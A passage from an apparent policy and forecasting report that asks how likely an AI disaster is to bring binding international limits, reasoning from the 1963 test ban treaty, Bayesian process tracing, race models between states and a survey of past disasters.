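Most accounts give the crisis some of the credit. Kimball and Boese write that after the crisis, and amid continuing protests about fallout, both governments were eager to ease tension and calm the public, which makes the crisis one of two causes. An essay on Not Even Past, a public history site linked to the University of Texas, argues that the crisis jolted Kennedy and Khrushchev into restarting the talks, but that the treaty rested on proposals the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already worked out. On this view, the shock and the preparation were both necessary. The crisis would still count as a success for *s*, since there would have been no treaty without it, but the success would be evidence about shocks that arrive when a usable draft is ready.

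Other accounts emphasize the people who ended the deadlock. Burr and Montford credit secret messages between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev, and then Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) links the breakthrough to Cousins, an American magazine editor who met Khrushchev privately several times and contributed some of the speech's wording. ("Track II" means informal diplomacy by people outside government.) If the treaty depended so much on a few individuals, the same crisis might easily have ended without one, which would be a reason to think *s* was well below 1 even in 1963.

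The main alternative to the crisis as an explanation for the treaty is the Soviet Union's quarrel with China. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. The Chinese leaders thought so too. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks with the Soviet leaders at about the same time as the Western negotiators, and he attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues. In June, the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, had already suggested that a test ban would depend on how those talks turned out. The quarrel fits the timing better than the crisis does, because it came to a head in the weeks when Khrushchev changed his position. However, when Harriman hinted that Moscow ought to worry about a Chinese bomb, Khrushchev showed no interest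 and said that having nuclear weapons would make the Chinese more restrained, which weakens this explanation. The two explanations also overlap, since Chinese leaders had criticised Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba.

Soviet fear of West Germany may have helped to cause both the missile crisis and the treaty, in which case the treaty could have followed the crisis without being caused by it. Burr and Montford list this fear among the reasons for Soviet interest in a test ban. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, trace the threatening moves that led to the crises over Berlin and Cuba to the same fear and to anxiety about American nuclear superiority. They also argue more broadly against an older school of historians who explained détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, as a direct result of nuclear danger. They accept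 that the danger mattered but think this explanation is too simple, and they add pressure from allies and from citizens at home.

Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente. This is relevant to *q* because Khrushchev wanted not only a test ban but also a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which the Western envoys supported only in words. If he wanted a wider settlement for reasons of his own, he might have accepted a test ban without a crisis. But he might have wanted that settlement because of the crisis, in which case the missed opportunity would be another effect of the crisis.

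None of these accounts gives a value for *q*, but together they make values near 0 or 1 hard to defend. A reader could reasonably choose any value from about 0.1 to 0.6, which would put her estimate of *s* between 39% and 25%.

### Turning a document into a likelihood ratio

Political scientists use the term *process tracing* for explaining a single case by searching its records for evidence of possible causes. In Fairfield and Charman's version, the researcher writes down mutually exclusive explanations and gives each a prior probability. For each piece of evidence, she imagines a world where one explanation is true and asks how likely she would be to find that evidence there. She then does the same for the other explanations. The ratio between her answers for any two explanations is their likelihood ratio.

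Their main example has much in common with the test ban. In 2005 the right-wing opposition in Chile accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the president had shamed it into agreement by appealing to equality during an election campaign. One piece of evidence is that, according to members of the governing coalition, resistance from the right had ruled out the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman compare her explanation with two others:

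- Chile's political institutions encourage the parties to cooperate. The institutions had not changed between the refusals and the acceptance, so the earlier refusals are very surprising on this explanation. Fairfield and Charman put the likelihood ratio at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the appeal to equality.
- The right's wealthy supporters had gradually lost their financial interest in the subsidy. A gradual change would also produce refusals first and acceptance later, so here the ratio is only about 2 to 1.

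The same reasoning applies to the Soviet refusals before the crisis. They are strong evidence against the idea that a constant pressure, such as fear of fallout, would have produced the treaty by itself in 1963, because that pressure also existed in 1959 and 1961. The evidence is much weaker against the idea that Soviet interests were changing, for example because of China.

Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat testimony as the fact that a person said something, without assuming that what they said was true. For Kuznetsov's statement of 28 August 1962, the evidence is therefore that he refused, at a private meeting, any treaty that allowed underground tests, not that Moscow would never accept one.

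If no ban was coming, a refusal would be no surprise, so the reader gives it a 95% chance. If steady pressure over fallout was about to bring a ban within a year, she would expect some sign of softening, especially in private, so she gives a flat refusal 40%. If Soviet interests were about to change, a refusal in August 1962 would still be likely, and she gives it 80%. Kuznetsov had seen the draft only the day before, and the Soviet Union was in the middle of a series of large atmospheric tests that it presumably wanted to finish. Like her other numbers, these are invented.

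| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the refusal | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban was coming by August 1963 | 70% | 95% | 79% |
| A ban was coming, through steady pressure over fallout | 15% | 40% | 7% |
| A ban was coming, through changing Soviet interests | 15% | 80% | 14% |

To get the posteriors, she multiplies each prior by the chance next to it and scales the results to sum to 100%. The last two rows add up to her *q*, which falls from 0.30 to 0.21. Her estimate of *s* after taking the treaty into account rises from 31% to 34%.

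Moscow refused the draft weeks before the crisis and signed something very like it the next summer. The refusal favours "no ban was coming" over the other two explanations combined by a ratio of only 1.6. It may seem like stronger evidence to someone reading the record for the first time, mostly because it is easy to forget how likely a refusal was in any case. Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, so that a likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. On this scale, the refusal is worth 2 decibels. They give 3 decibels as roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice, and about 30 as the level at which evidence is decisive.

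The next piece of evidence is that Khrushchev held out for eight months and gave way as the quarrel with China reached a crisis. A reader who thinks this timing is twice as likely if a ban was coming anyway would raise her *q* back to 0.35 and lower her estimate of *s* to 30%, almost where it began.

She should not treat related documents as independent. Once she knows that Moscow refused a partial ban in 1961, its refusal in 1962 is less surprising under every explanation, so the two refusals together carry less weight than the sum of their separate weights. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each item as if all the earlier ones were known, though they admit that this can be extremely difficult.

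### An objection to the method

In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued that this use of Bayes' rule, as researchers currently practise it, introduces more bias than it removes. She objected in part to the requirement that explanations exclude one another, since causes in politics often work together. In the case of the test ban, the crisis may have made Khrushchev want an agreement while the quarrel with China made him willing to accept a partial one. A researcher who has to choose between "the crisis" and "China" will get a misleading answer even if her calculations are correct.

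Andrew Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022) that explanations can be mutually exclusive even when they include more than one cause. Fairfield and Charman had already turned two possible motives for a president's decision into five explanations in their earlier article, ranging from almost entirely one motive, through an even mixture, to almost entirely the other. For the test ban, a separate explanation could be that the crisis and the quarrel together led to the treaty, but neither would have done so alone.

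The reply answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one, because every added explanation needs its own prior and likelihoods, and nobody has a good way to choose them. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that explicit calculation becomes unmanageable for all but fairly simple causal models. Their analysis of the Chilean reform takes up more pages than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They also warn that small changes in the numbers can decide the result when the evidence points in different directions, as it does for the test ban. If the reader had given the refusal a 90% chance under changing Soviet interests, rather than 80%, her *q* would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.23. But if she had found the eight-month delay five times as likely when a ban was coming anyway, rather than twice, her *q* would have been 0.58. She can't use the calculation to decide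 which figure is right, but she can use it to see that the timing is the piece of evidence to investigate further.

### When the order of events is enough

A forecaster who wants only the total chance of a limit after a disaster doesn't need to know what caused the treaty. She can record 1963 as a shock followed by a limit, even if the limit was already on its way. With *q* at 0.3, taking account of the treaty raises the reader's estimate of the total chance from 45% to 52% (1 − 0.7 × 0.69).

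She can apply that 52% to AI only if a limit on AI is about as likely to be on its way when the disaster comes as the test ban was in October 1962. If *q* for AI is 0.05, the same estimate of *s* gives a total chance of 1 − 0.95 × 0.69, or 34%. She would have overstated the chance by 18 points if she had relied only on the order of events.

There is good reason to think that *q* is lower for AI. By October 1962, the American, British and Soviet governments had spent years negotiating specifically over nuclear testing. All three had stopped testing for almost three years, and two of them had tabled a text close to the one that all three later signed. Their citizens also objected to testing, independently of any crisis, because they did not want radioactive fallout in their food. There is no publicly known comparable draft between the United States and China that would limit what AI either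 may build. *q* should rise if one appears, or if steady and visible harm from AI gives voters in both countries a reason to want such limits.

The lack of a draft treaty may also lower *s*. If the missile crisis produced a treaty only because negotiators already had a text ready, a shock of the same size would have less effect where no text exists, and even 34% would be too high.

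## How closely an AI disaster would resemble the missile crisis

So far, this report has for convenience used one number, *s*, for the effects of both the missile crisis and an AI disaster. But even if we knew exactly how much the crisis contributed to the test ban, we would still have to judge how much of that knowledge applies to AI. This uncertainty somewhat weakens the 1963 evidence, in addition to any doubt about what caused the treaty.

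### The shock itself

The missile crisis was a confrontation between two leaders, and it frightened both of them in the same week. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, repeats an estimate attributed to Kennedy that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. People usually imagine AI disasters as accidents or misuse. The economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives three examples: a trading program sets off a global financial crash, a system that balances an electricity grid cuts power to hospitals, and a group outside any government uses a freely available model to make a new pathogen. Such an event might hit only one of the two rival countries. The other's leaders could conclude that their rival had been careless, which would give them no reason to limit their own programme. This makes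 a treaty less likely after an AI disaster than after a crisis like Cuba, although an accident is easier for diplomats in one respect, because neither government has to back down in front of the other.

A deadly AI disaster could create more pressure for limits than the missile crisis did. The crisis caused no mass deaths, and an official who wanted to could take its peaceful end as proof that deterrence worked. Such a reassuring conclusion would be much harder to defend if an AI disaster killed thousands of people, and voters would probably demand action. But the deaths could also divide the two governments, particularly if one suspected the other of causing the disaster.

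### The parties and the price

In 1963 the governments owned the weapons and could stop atmospheric tests by giving an order. Private companies build most of the leading American AI systems, so a government that signed a limit would have to impose it on them through domestic law. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the formal conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. Private ownership therefore makes a limit harder to reach and to keep. This difference may not last, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for a future in which states are involved in the major AI projects. State ownership doesn't remove opposition, though, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have blocked the test ban from inside the American government.

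The missing draft treaty, which may lower both *q* and *s* for AI, is the easiest difference to remove. Researchers have already proposed limits, and Finke works from one of them, a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He notes that the writers of such proposals have paid little attention to how the limits would end. Some of the wording could come from older treaties. The test ban lets a party leave on three months' notice. Finke recommends four months for AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the parties would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one.

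A more lasting difference is how much military power each side would have to give up. The test ban let both superpowers go on improving their warheads underground. A ceiling on training would restrict one of the main ways of making AI more powerful, and governments would also give up some of the economic growth they expect from it. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a strict ceiling, the United States would have to stop using one of its advantages and China would have to accept being behind. This makes a broad limit much less likely than a test ban was. It matters far less for a limit that is narrow, as the 1963 treaty was. A ban on connecting AI systems to nuclear launch controls, for example, would be binding but wouldn't require either side to give up much.

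### What each side can see from outside

Each side could check the other's compliance with the 1963 treaty from its own territory. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspections, and the governments couldn't agree on them. In this respect, training AI systems is more like testing underground.

Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China might check an agreement on AI. They would track the specialised chips that training requires, because few companies make them and a secret data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. But knowing where the chips are doesn't show how they are being used. A government could cheat by spreading one large training run over many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and outside measurements such as power consumption would probably not expose it.

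For a closer check, an inspector could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Engineers could restrict the flow of data into and out of small groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't contribute usefully to a large training run. A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could record its activity without revealing company secrets, and Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years. But they found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

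Large AI projects are easier to notice. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that countries can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Finke (2026) still plans for the pessimistic case in which the parties have no technical means of halting each other's development. He also points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a ceiling on computing power.

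The difference in detectability remains if an agreement has no inspectors, but it shrinks considerably if both governments admit them. That condition is hard to meet. In early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections a year apart, yet they never agreed on a number. The negotiations are a discouraging precedent for limits that require visits, although the test ban itself is a good precedent for limits that each side can check from its own territory.

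### The similarity weight

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use an old trial to help interpret a new one with somewhat different patients. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, set out a method for doing this, called the *power prior*. They take the likelihood of the old data under each hypothesis and raise it to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. For the test ban, this power is the *similarity weight*, *w*. At *w* = 1 the old case counts in full, and at *w* = 0 it doesn't count at all. Raising both likelihoods to the power *w* does the same to their ratio:

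posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

If *w* is 0.5, the imagined reader takes the square root of her likelihood ratio. Her ratio of 7, which assumes that there would have been no treaty without the crisis, becomes about 2.6. Her odds of H rise from 1:4 to 2.6:4, a probability of 40%, and her estimate of *s* for an AI disaster is 34%.

| *w* | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate of *s* for AI |
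|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 4.3 | 41% |
| 1 | 7 | 48% |

With a beta prior, a success at half weight adds half a case. Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(1.5, 9), which raises the estimate from 10% to 14%, while a full case would raise it to 18%. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains the weight in the same way, saying that an old study of 100 patients with a weight of 0.5 is worth 50 patients in the new one. It also reports that the main criticism of the method is that the weight is hard to choose.

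The weight given to older evidence can greatly affect the result. Ibrahim and Chen used a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 823 patients to help analyse a later trial of 183 patients with inherited bleeding disorders. When the older trial had an average weight of about 0.02, the 95% range for the drug's effect ran from clearly helpful to clearly harmful. With an average weight of 0.53, the whole range was on the helpful side, but only just. They recommend repeating an analysis with several weights, some small and some large, rather than relying on one.

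A formula for the best weight does now exist. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived it for predicting new data, mainly with large samples in mind. For a single yes-or-no case it reduces to

*w* = 1 / (1 + 2*D*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If nuclear shocks brought limits 70% of the time and AI disasters did so 23% of the time, *D* would be about 0.5 and *w* would be 0.5. But anyone who knew those two frequencies would have no need of the test ban. What the formula does show is that a difference between the two settings puts a ceiling on what the old one can teach. With *D* at 0.5, even a hundred nuclear shocks would be worth only about one AI disaster.

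The weight for 1963 therefore has to be a judgement. One way to choose it is to ask how likely AI disasters are to work like nuclear shocks. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the two share the same *s*, and that 1963 is otherwise irrelevant, would average 48% and 22% to get 35%. This is almost the same as the result for *w* = 0.5.

A low *w* means that 1963 is weak evidence about AI limits, not that limits are unlikely. It can only pull the reader's estimate back towards the 22% she started with. Some differences between the cases make limits more or less likely, and she needs to allow for those separately. If she believed that shocks work the same way in both settings but that the cost and secrecy of AI halve their effect, she should count 1963 in full and then halve her 48% to 24%. She should not also lower *w* for the same reason.

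### Why nuclear weapons might be the right comparison

In online discussions of AI safety, some people argue that nuclear weapons are the best comparison available, and object to comparing an AI disaster with Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001. They say politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not clearly at risk, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including heads of government and their families. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. If that is right, the test ban deserves a lot of weight, because it is a case of leaders limiting something they thought might kill them.

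Finke makes a similar assumption, that governments negotiating over AI would take its risks about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. He supports it with a 2023 statement in which leading figures in AI compared the two risks, and adds that states willing to negotiate would probably share this view. His second reason is sound for his purpose, which is to design an agreement for governments that want one. But it doesn't show whether a disaster would make governments want one, which is what *s* measures.

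People who make the nuclear comparison often conclude that limits on AI don't require a disaster. They say governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and could understand AI just as early. If so, limits might come without a shock, so *q* would be higher and a disaster would add less. Their opponents reply that most people change their minds about danger only after a vivid experience. The nuclear example partly supports both sides. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details, and eighteen years later they had agreed only to move their tests underground.

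The argument also depends on what leaders believe about AI. In October 1962, everyone in the White House and the Kremlin already knew that a hydrogen bomb could kill them. A disaster that crashed the stock market or shut down hospitals would show that AI can do serious damage, but a president could accept that without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

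Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work that humans can. The system is worth *V* if it works safely, which has probability *π*. If it doesn't, a catastrophe costs each state *D*, regardless of who deployed it. Deploying costs *I*, and the loser of the race gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

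deploying first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other. The remainder, (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, doesn't contain *D*. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *V* be 60, *π* 0.8, *I* 10 and *S* zero, and suppose that a warning shot leads both states to believe they would each lose 300 in a catastrophe, not 100.

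| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | 18 | −22 |
| Letting the rival deploy first | −20 | −60 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 38 | 38 |

After the warning shot, a state expects to lose by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of *V* where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* grows. He concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system, or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

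A warning shot may even speed up the race. If each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's and gives the rival only a 70% chance of deploying safely, the advantage of deploying first rises from 48 when *D* is 100 to 68 when *D* is 300. This is because the more a state fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful.

### What happens when the assumptions change

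Tan notes that *D* still cancels with more than two competitors. It also cancels if one state would suffer more than the other, because each state compares its own two payoffs and both include its own *D*. A more equal division of the prize weakens the race, and an equal one ends it, but *D* still cancels.

The cancellation fails if a catastrophe would hurt the state that caused it more than its rival, which seems likely for a disaster short of human extinction. For example, a failed system might wreck the power grid only in the country that runs it. The extra harm appears only in the first line, so it doesn't cancel. Waiting also becomes more attractive if it gives engineers more time for safety research that makes the rival's later system less likely to fail.

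The most important assumption is that somebody will deploy. Tan's states choose between going first and going second, and the table has no row for both holding back. If that outcome is worth zero to each, then when *D* is 100, a state that trusts its rival to hold back still gains 18 by deploying, so both would be tempted to break a pact. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. When *D* is 300, a state that deploys alone loses 22, so it does best to hold back if it is sure its rival will too. This is a *stag hunt*. After the warning shot, then, both states would keep a pact if they trusted each other.

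*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online forum essay, makes this argument with a simpler model. Its result depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and on how bad that would be compared with the benefit of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas building an uncontrollable AI is the same as setting it off. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. In the essay's model, that is true only for someone who values winning at least as much as they fear doom.

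Other models also leave room for cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a slower, safer path to AGI and a faster, riskier one. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the countries in this model choose before the race begins, while those in his model are already racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is the better strategy. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

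These disagreements are largely about whether a state that holds back can count on its rival to do the same. Tan accepts that a state would stop racing and weigh the danger of a catastrophe again if it could reliably see that its rival was years from success. But he expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

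### Whether the model would have predicted 1963

Tan doesn't apply the cancellation effect to the Cold War. In a nuclear standoff, he argues, a state that waits survives, so the more harm a war would do, the less attractive a first strike becomes. But the 1963 treaty limited tests, and one can apply his reasoning about races to those. The crisis raised both governments' sense of how much harm they would suffer in a nuclear war brought on by the arms race. In Tan's reasoning that harm cancels out, so the crisis shouldn't have changed either side's willingness to stop testing in the atmosphere. If the military gain from those tests was large, both sides should have gone on testing after October 1962. If it was small, because they could test underground instead, they should have been ready to stop before the crisis.

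The model could therefore fit a test ban that was coming anyway, or one that followed from the Soviet quarrel with China, but not one that the crisis caused by making nuclear war more frightening. A reader who thinks *q* was low in 1963 has some reason to doubt that cancellation is a general rule. Tan could answer that no government expected to dominate the world by testing in the atmosphere, so the test ban never involved the kind of prize that drives the race in his model.

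The two governments also had an option missing from Tan's table. They could stop testing together, and each could see from its own territory that the other had stopped. If governments find a way to do the same for AI training, the main argument for a low *w* becomes much weaker. If they can't, even a *w* of zero may give too high an estimate, because it would leave the reader at 22% when Tan's reasoning suggests a lower figure.

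## Which past events to count alongside 1963

The less an AI disaster resembles the missile crisis, the closer the imagined reader stays to her starting estimate of 22%, which was an invented figure. She could base that estimate on evidence by listing other shocks and counting how many brought a binding limit. The share can be anything from zero to more than half, depending on which shocks she lists and what she accepts as a binding limit.

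### One event in many classes

To estimate the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year, an insurer uses the death rate of past customers like her. Those customers are the *reference class*. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses this example to show a trade-off. If the insurer insists on people identical to Alice, the class is empty. If it accepts people who differ from her, it can group them by age, weight or illness, and each grouping gives a different death rate.

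The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they had reliable statistics. His advice doesn't help when an event falls into two narrow classes and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, though only 10 of them paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% if we class him with the Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. (With exactly ten payers, the puzzle has an accidental solution. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, so the one person in both groups must have paid. With eleven payers the difficulty is real.)

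An AI disaster could also be grouped with industrial accidents, epidemics, cyberattacks or military crises. A question on an online forum, *How will the world respond to “AI x-risk warning shots”*, suggests COVID-19 and Hiroshima as possible guides. Both are discouraging. After Hiroshima, talks on international control of atomic energy failed and an arms race followed, while COVID-19 has led to a treaty that is still unfinished.

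The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every theory of probability useful enough to guide decisions faces the reference class problem. He thinks part of it disappears once we accept that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. On this view, a treaty has one chance given a nuclear crisis and another given an industrial accident, but no single chance that applies to every shock. Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which of these chances to act on.

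Roth and Tolbert show that choosing which cases to count is less of a problem for someone who makes thousands of predictions. If a hospital has two models that disagree about many patients, those patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. A forecaster of AI treaties has no such test. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a binding limit after an AI disaster at 10% and another puts it at 40%. If the disaster happens and no limit follows, the evidence favours the first analyst by a factor of only 1.5.

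### What followed seven disasters

In 2025, the newsletter The Option Space published a survey of what governments agreed after seven well-known disasters and scares. The table lists the events by date.

| Event | What governments agreed | Delay | Legal force | Does it limit an activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Safety reviews for countries that ask for them | 3 years | None | No |
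| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years | Binding | Yes, it phases out ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Binding | No |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2 years | Binding, but a revision of older rules | Hardly |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Action plan on nuclear safety | 6 months | None | No |
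| Ebola epidemic, 2014 | No new binding agreement | – | – | – |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years | None until 60 countries ratify it | No |

Campaigners for AI treaties cite Chernobyl most readily because the response was fast and binding. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the convention.

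The convention requires a state to report any nuclear accident that may spread dangerous radiation across a border, and a companion convention deals with emergency help. Neither restricts how anyone builds or runs a reactor, and *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that neither covers operational safety or accident prevention. In 1991 GAO reported that compliance with nuclear safety standards was still voluntary everywhere, and that the United States and other governments saw mandatory standards as a threat to their sovereignty. A binding Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it mostly leaves the detailed standards to each country.

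The two 1986 conventions also resemble the test ban in having a long history. A group of experts met in June 1982 to discuss cooperation after accidents, and their work led to the IAEA's voluntary *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines on which the notification convention was based. After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries produced both draft conventions in only five weeks, according to the IAEA. The disaster turned voluntary guidance into law, but Soviet officials had already helped to write much of the content. The think tank Chatham House therefore overstates the change when it says Cold War tensions had blocked the conventions until the disaster.

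The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement in the table that clearly meets the definition of a binding limit. The Option Space credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. But governments were probably already moving toward this treaty, too, before the ozone hole was known. They had adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole. They had also asked for talks on a protocol, to be ready by 1987 if possible. The survey adds that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing regulation.

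### How the definition changes the count

The two epidemics with agreements are the hardest cases to classify. The Option Space doesn't count the 2005 health regulations as a new treaty, because they revised an existing framework. But the regulations bind World Health Organization members that don't opt out, so a researcher interested in legal force would have good reason to include them. Most of their provisions cover detecting and reporting outbreaks. They also bar governments from restricting travel and trade more than is necessary to protect health, which is a limit of a sort, though not on anything that causes epidemics.

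For COVID-19, even the outcome is in dispute. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks from which the United States withdrew, according to TRT World's *WHO adopts pandemic treaty to tackle future health crises*. Governments can't ratify the agreement until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. They missed their May 2026 deadline and in November reaffirmed their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Under a clause quoted in India Today NE's *WHO adopts first global Pandemic Agreement*, the agreement gives WHO's staff no power to require specific actions from countries.

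The Option Space calls the pandemic agreement the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. Chatham House treats the pandemic that led to it as the clearest failure among its cases, one that produced little or no lasting international architecture. Both descriptions are defensible, since the agreement exists but does not yet bind anyone.

The next table shows how many of the seven events were successes under each of five definitions. The last column estimates the chance that the next event will be a success, using Laplace's rule of succession, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of successes in *n* events.

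| What counts as a success | Successes out of 7 | Frequency | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty or revised binding rules | 4 | 57% | 56% |
| New treaty adopted | 3 | 43% | 44% |
| New treaty in force | 2 | 29% | 33% |
| Treaty in force that limits an activity | 1 | 14% | 22% |
| The same, with no talks already under way | 0 | 0% | 11% |

The estimate falls from 56% to 11% although the historical facts stay the same. The fourth row is the relevant one for AI limits, because a duty to report accidents wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Its estimate of 22% happens to equal the reader's starting figure, but this gives the figure little support, because one success in seven with Laplace's flat prior gives a middle 90% range from 5% to 47%.

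### How the cases were chosen

A list of cases gives a useful frequency only if its compiler chose them without regard to how they turned out. The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, distinct and often mentioned in discussions of AI governance, and that varied in how much cooperation followed. That variation helps explain what separated successes from failures, which was the survey's purpose. But "three in seven" doesn't show how often successes occur, because a survey designed for contrast will always include some. Similarly, a doctor who compares fifty patients with fifty healthy people can learn a lot about the causes of a disease, but she can't conclude that half the population has it. Choosing cases that are often mentioned distorts the frequency further, because people tend to forget shocks that led to nothing.

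The survey concludes that a shock is more likely to bring an agreement when five conditions are already in place:

- an established institution can convene governments and draft a treaty;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the political incentives of the main governments are aligned;
- a workable solution is available.

These conditions explain some of the contrasts well. Three Mile Island released little radiation and exposed faults that the United States could fix on its own. Chernobyl contaminated other countries, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA. According to the survey, the dispute over COVID-19's origin also made cooperation harder, although WHO existed and the harm was global.

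Other cases fit the list less well. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before scientists confirmed what was causing the ozone hole, so a clear cause was less important there than the list suggests. Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, and the IAEA could still convene governments. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. The writers warn that the conditions overlap and describe their findings as a rough map, not a predictive model.

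The missile crisis meets some of the conditions. A draft treaty and a standing committee in Geneva already existed, although the three governments finished the treaty in direct talks. Everyone knew who had put the missiles in Cuba. But the crisis did almost no physical harm outside Cuba, and historians disagree about how well the two governments' incentives were aligned and why. According to the survey, AI lacks the necessary institutions, and the cause of a failure would probably be hard to establish because people could blame the model, the company that deployed it or someone who attacked it.

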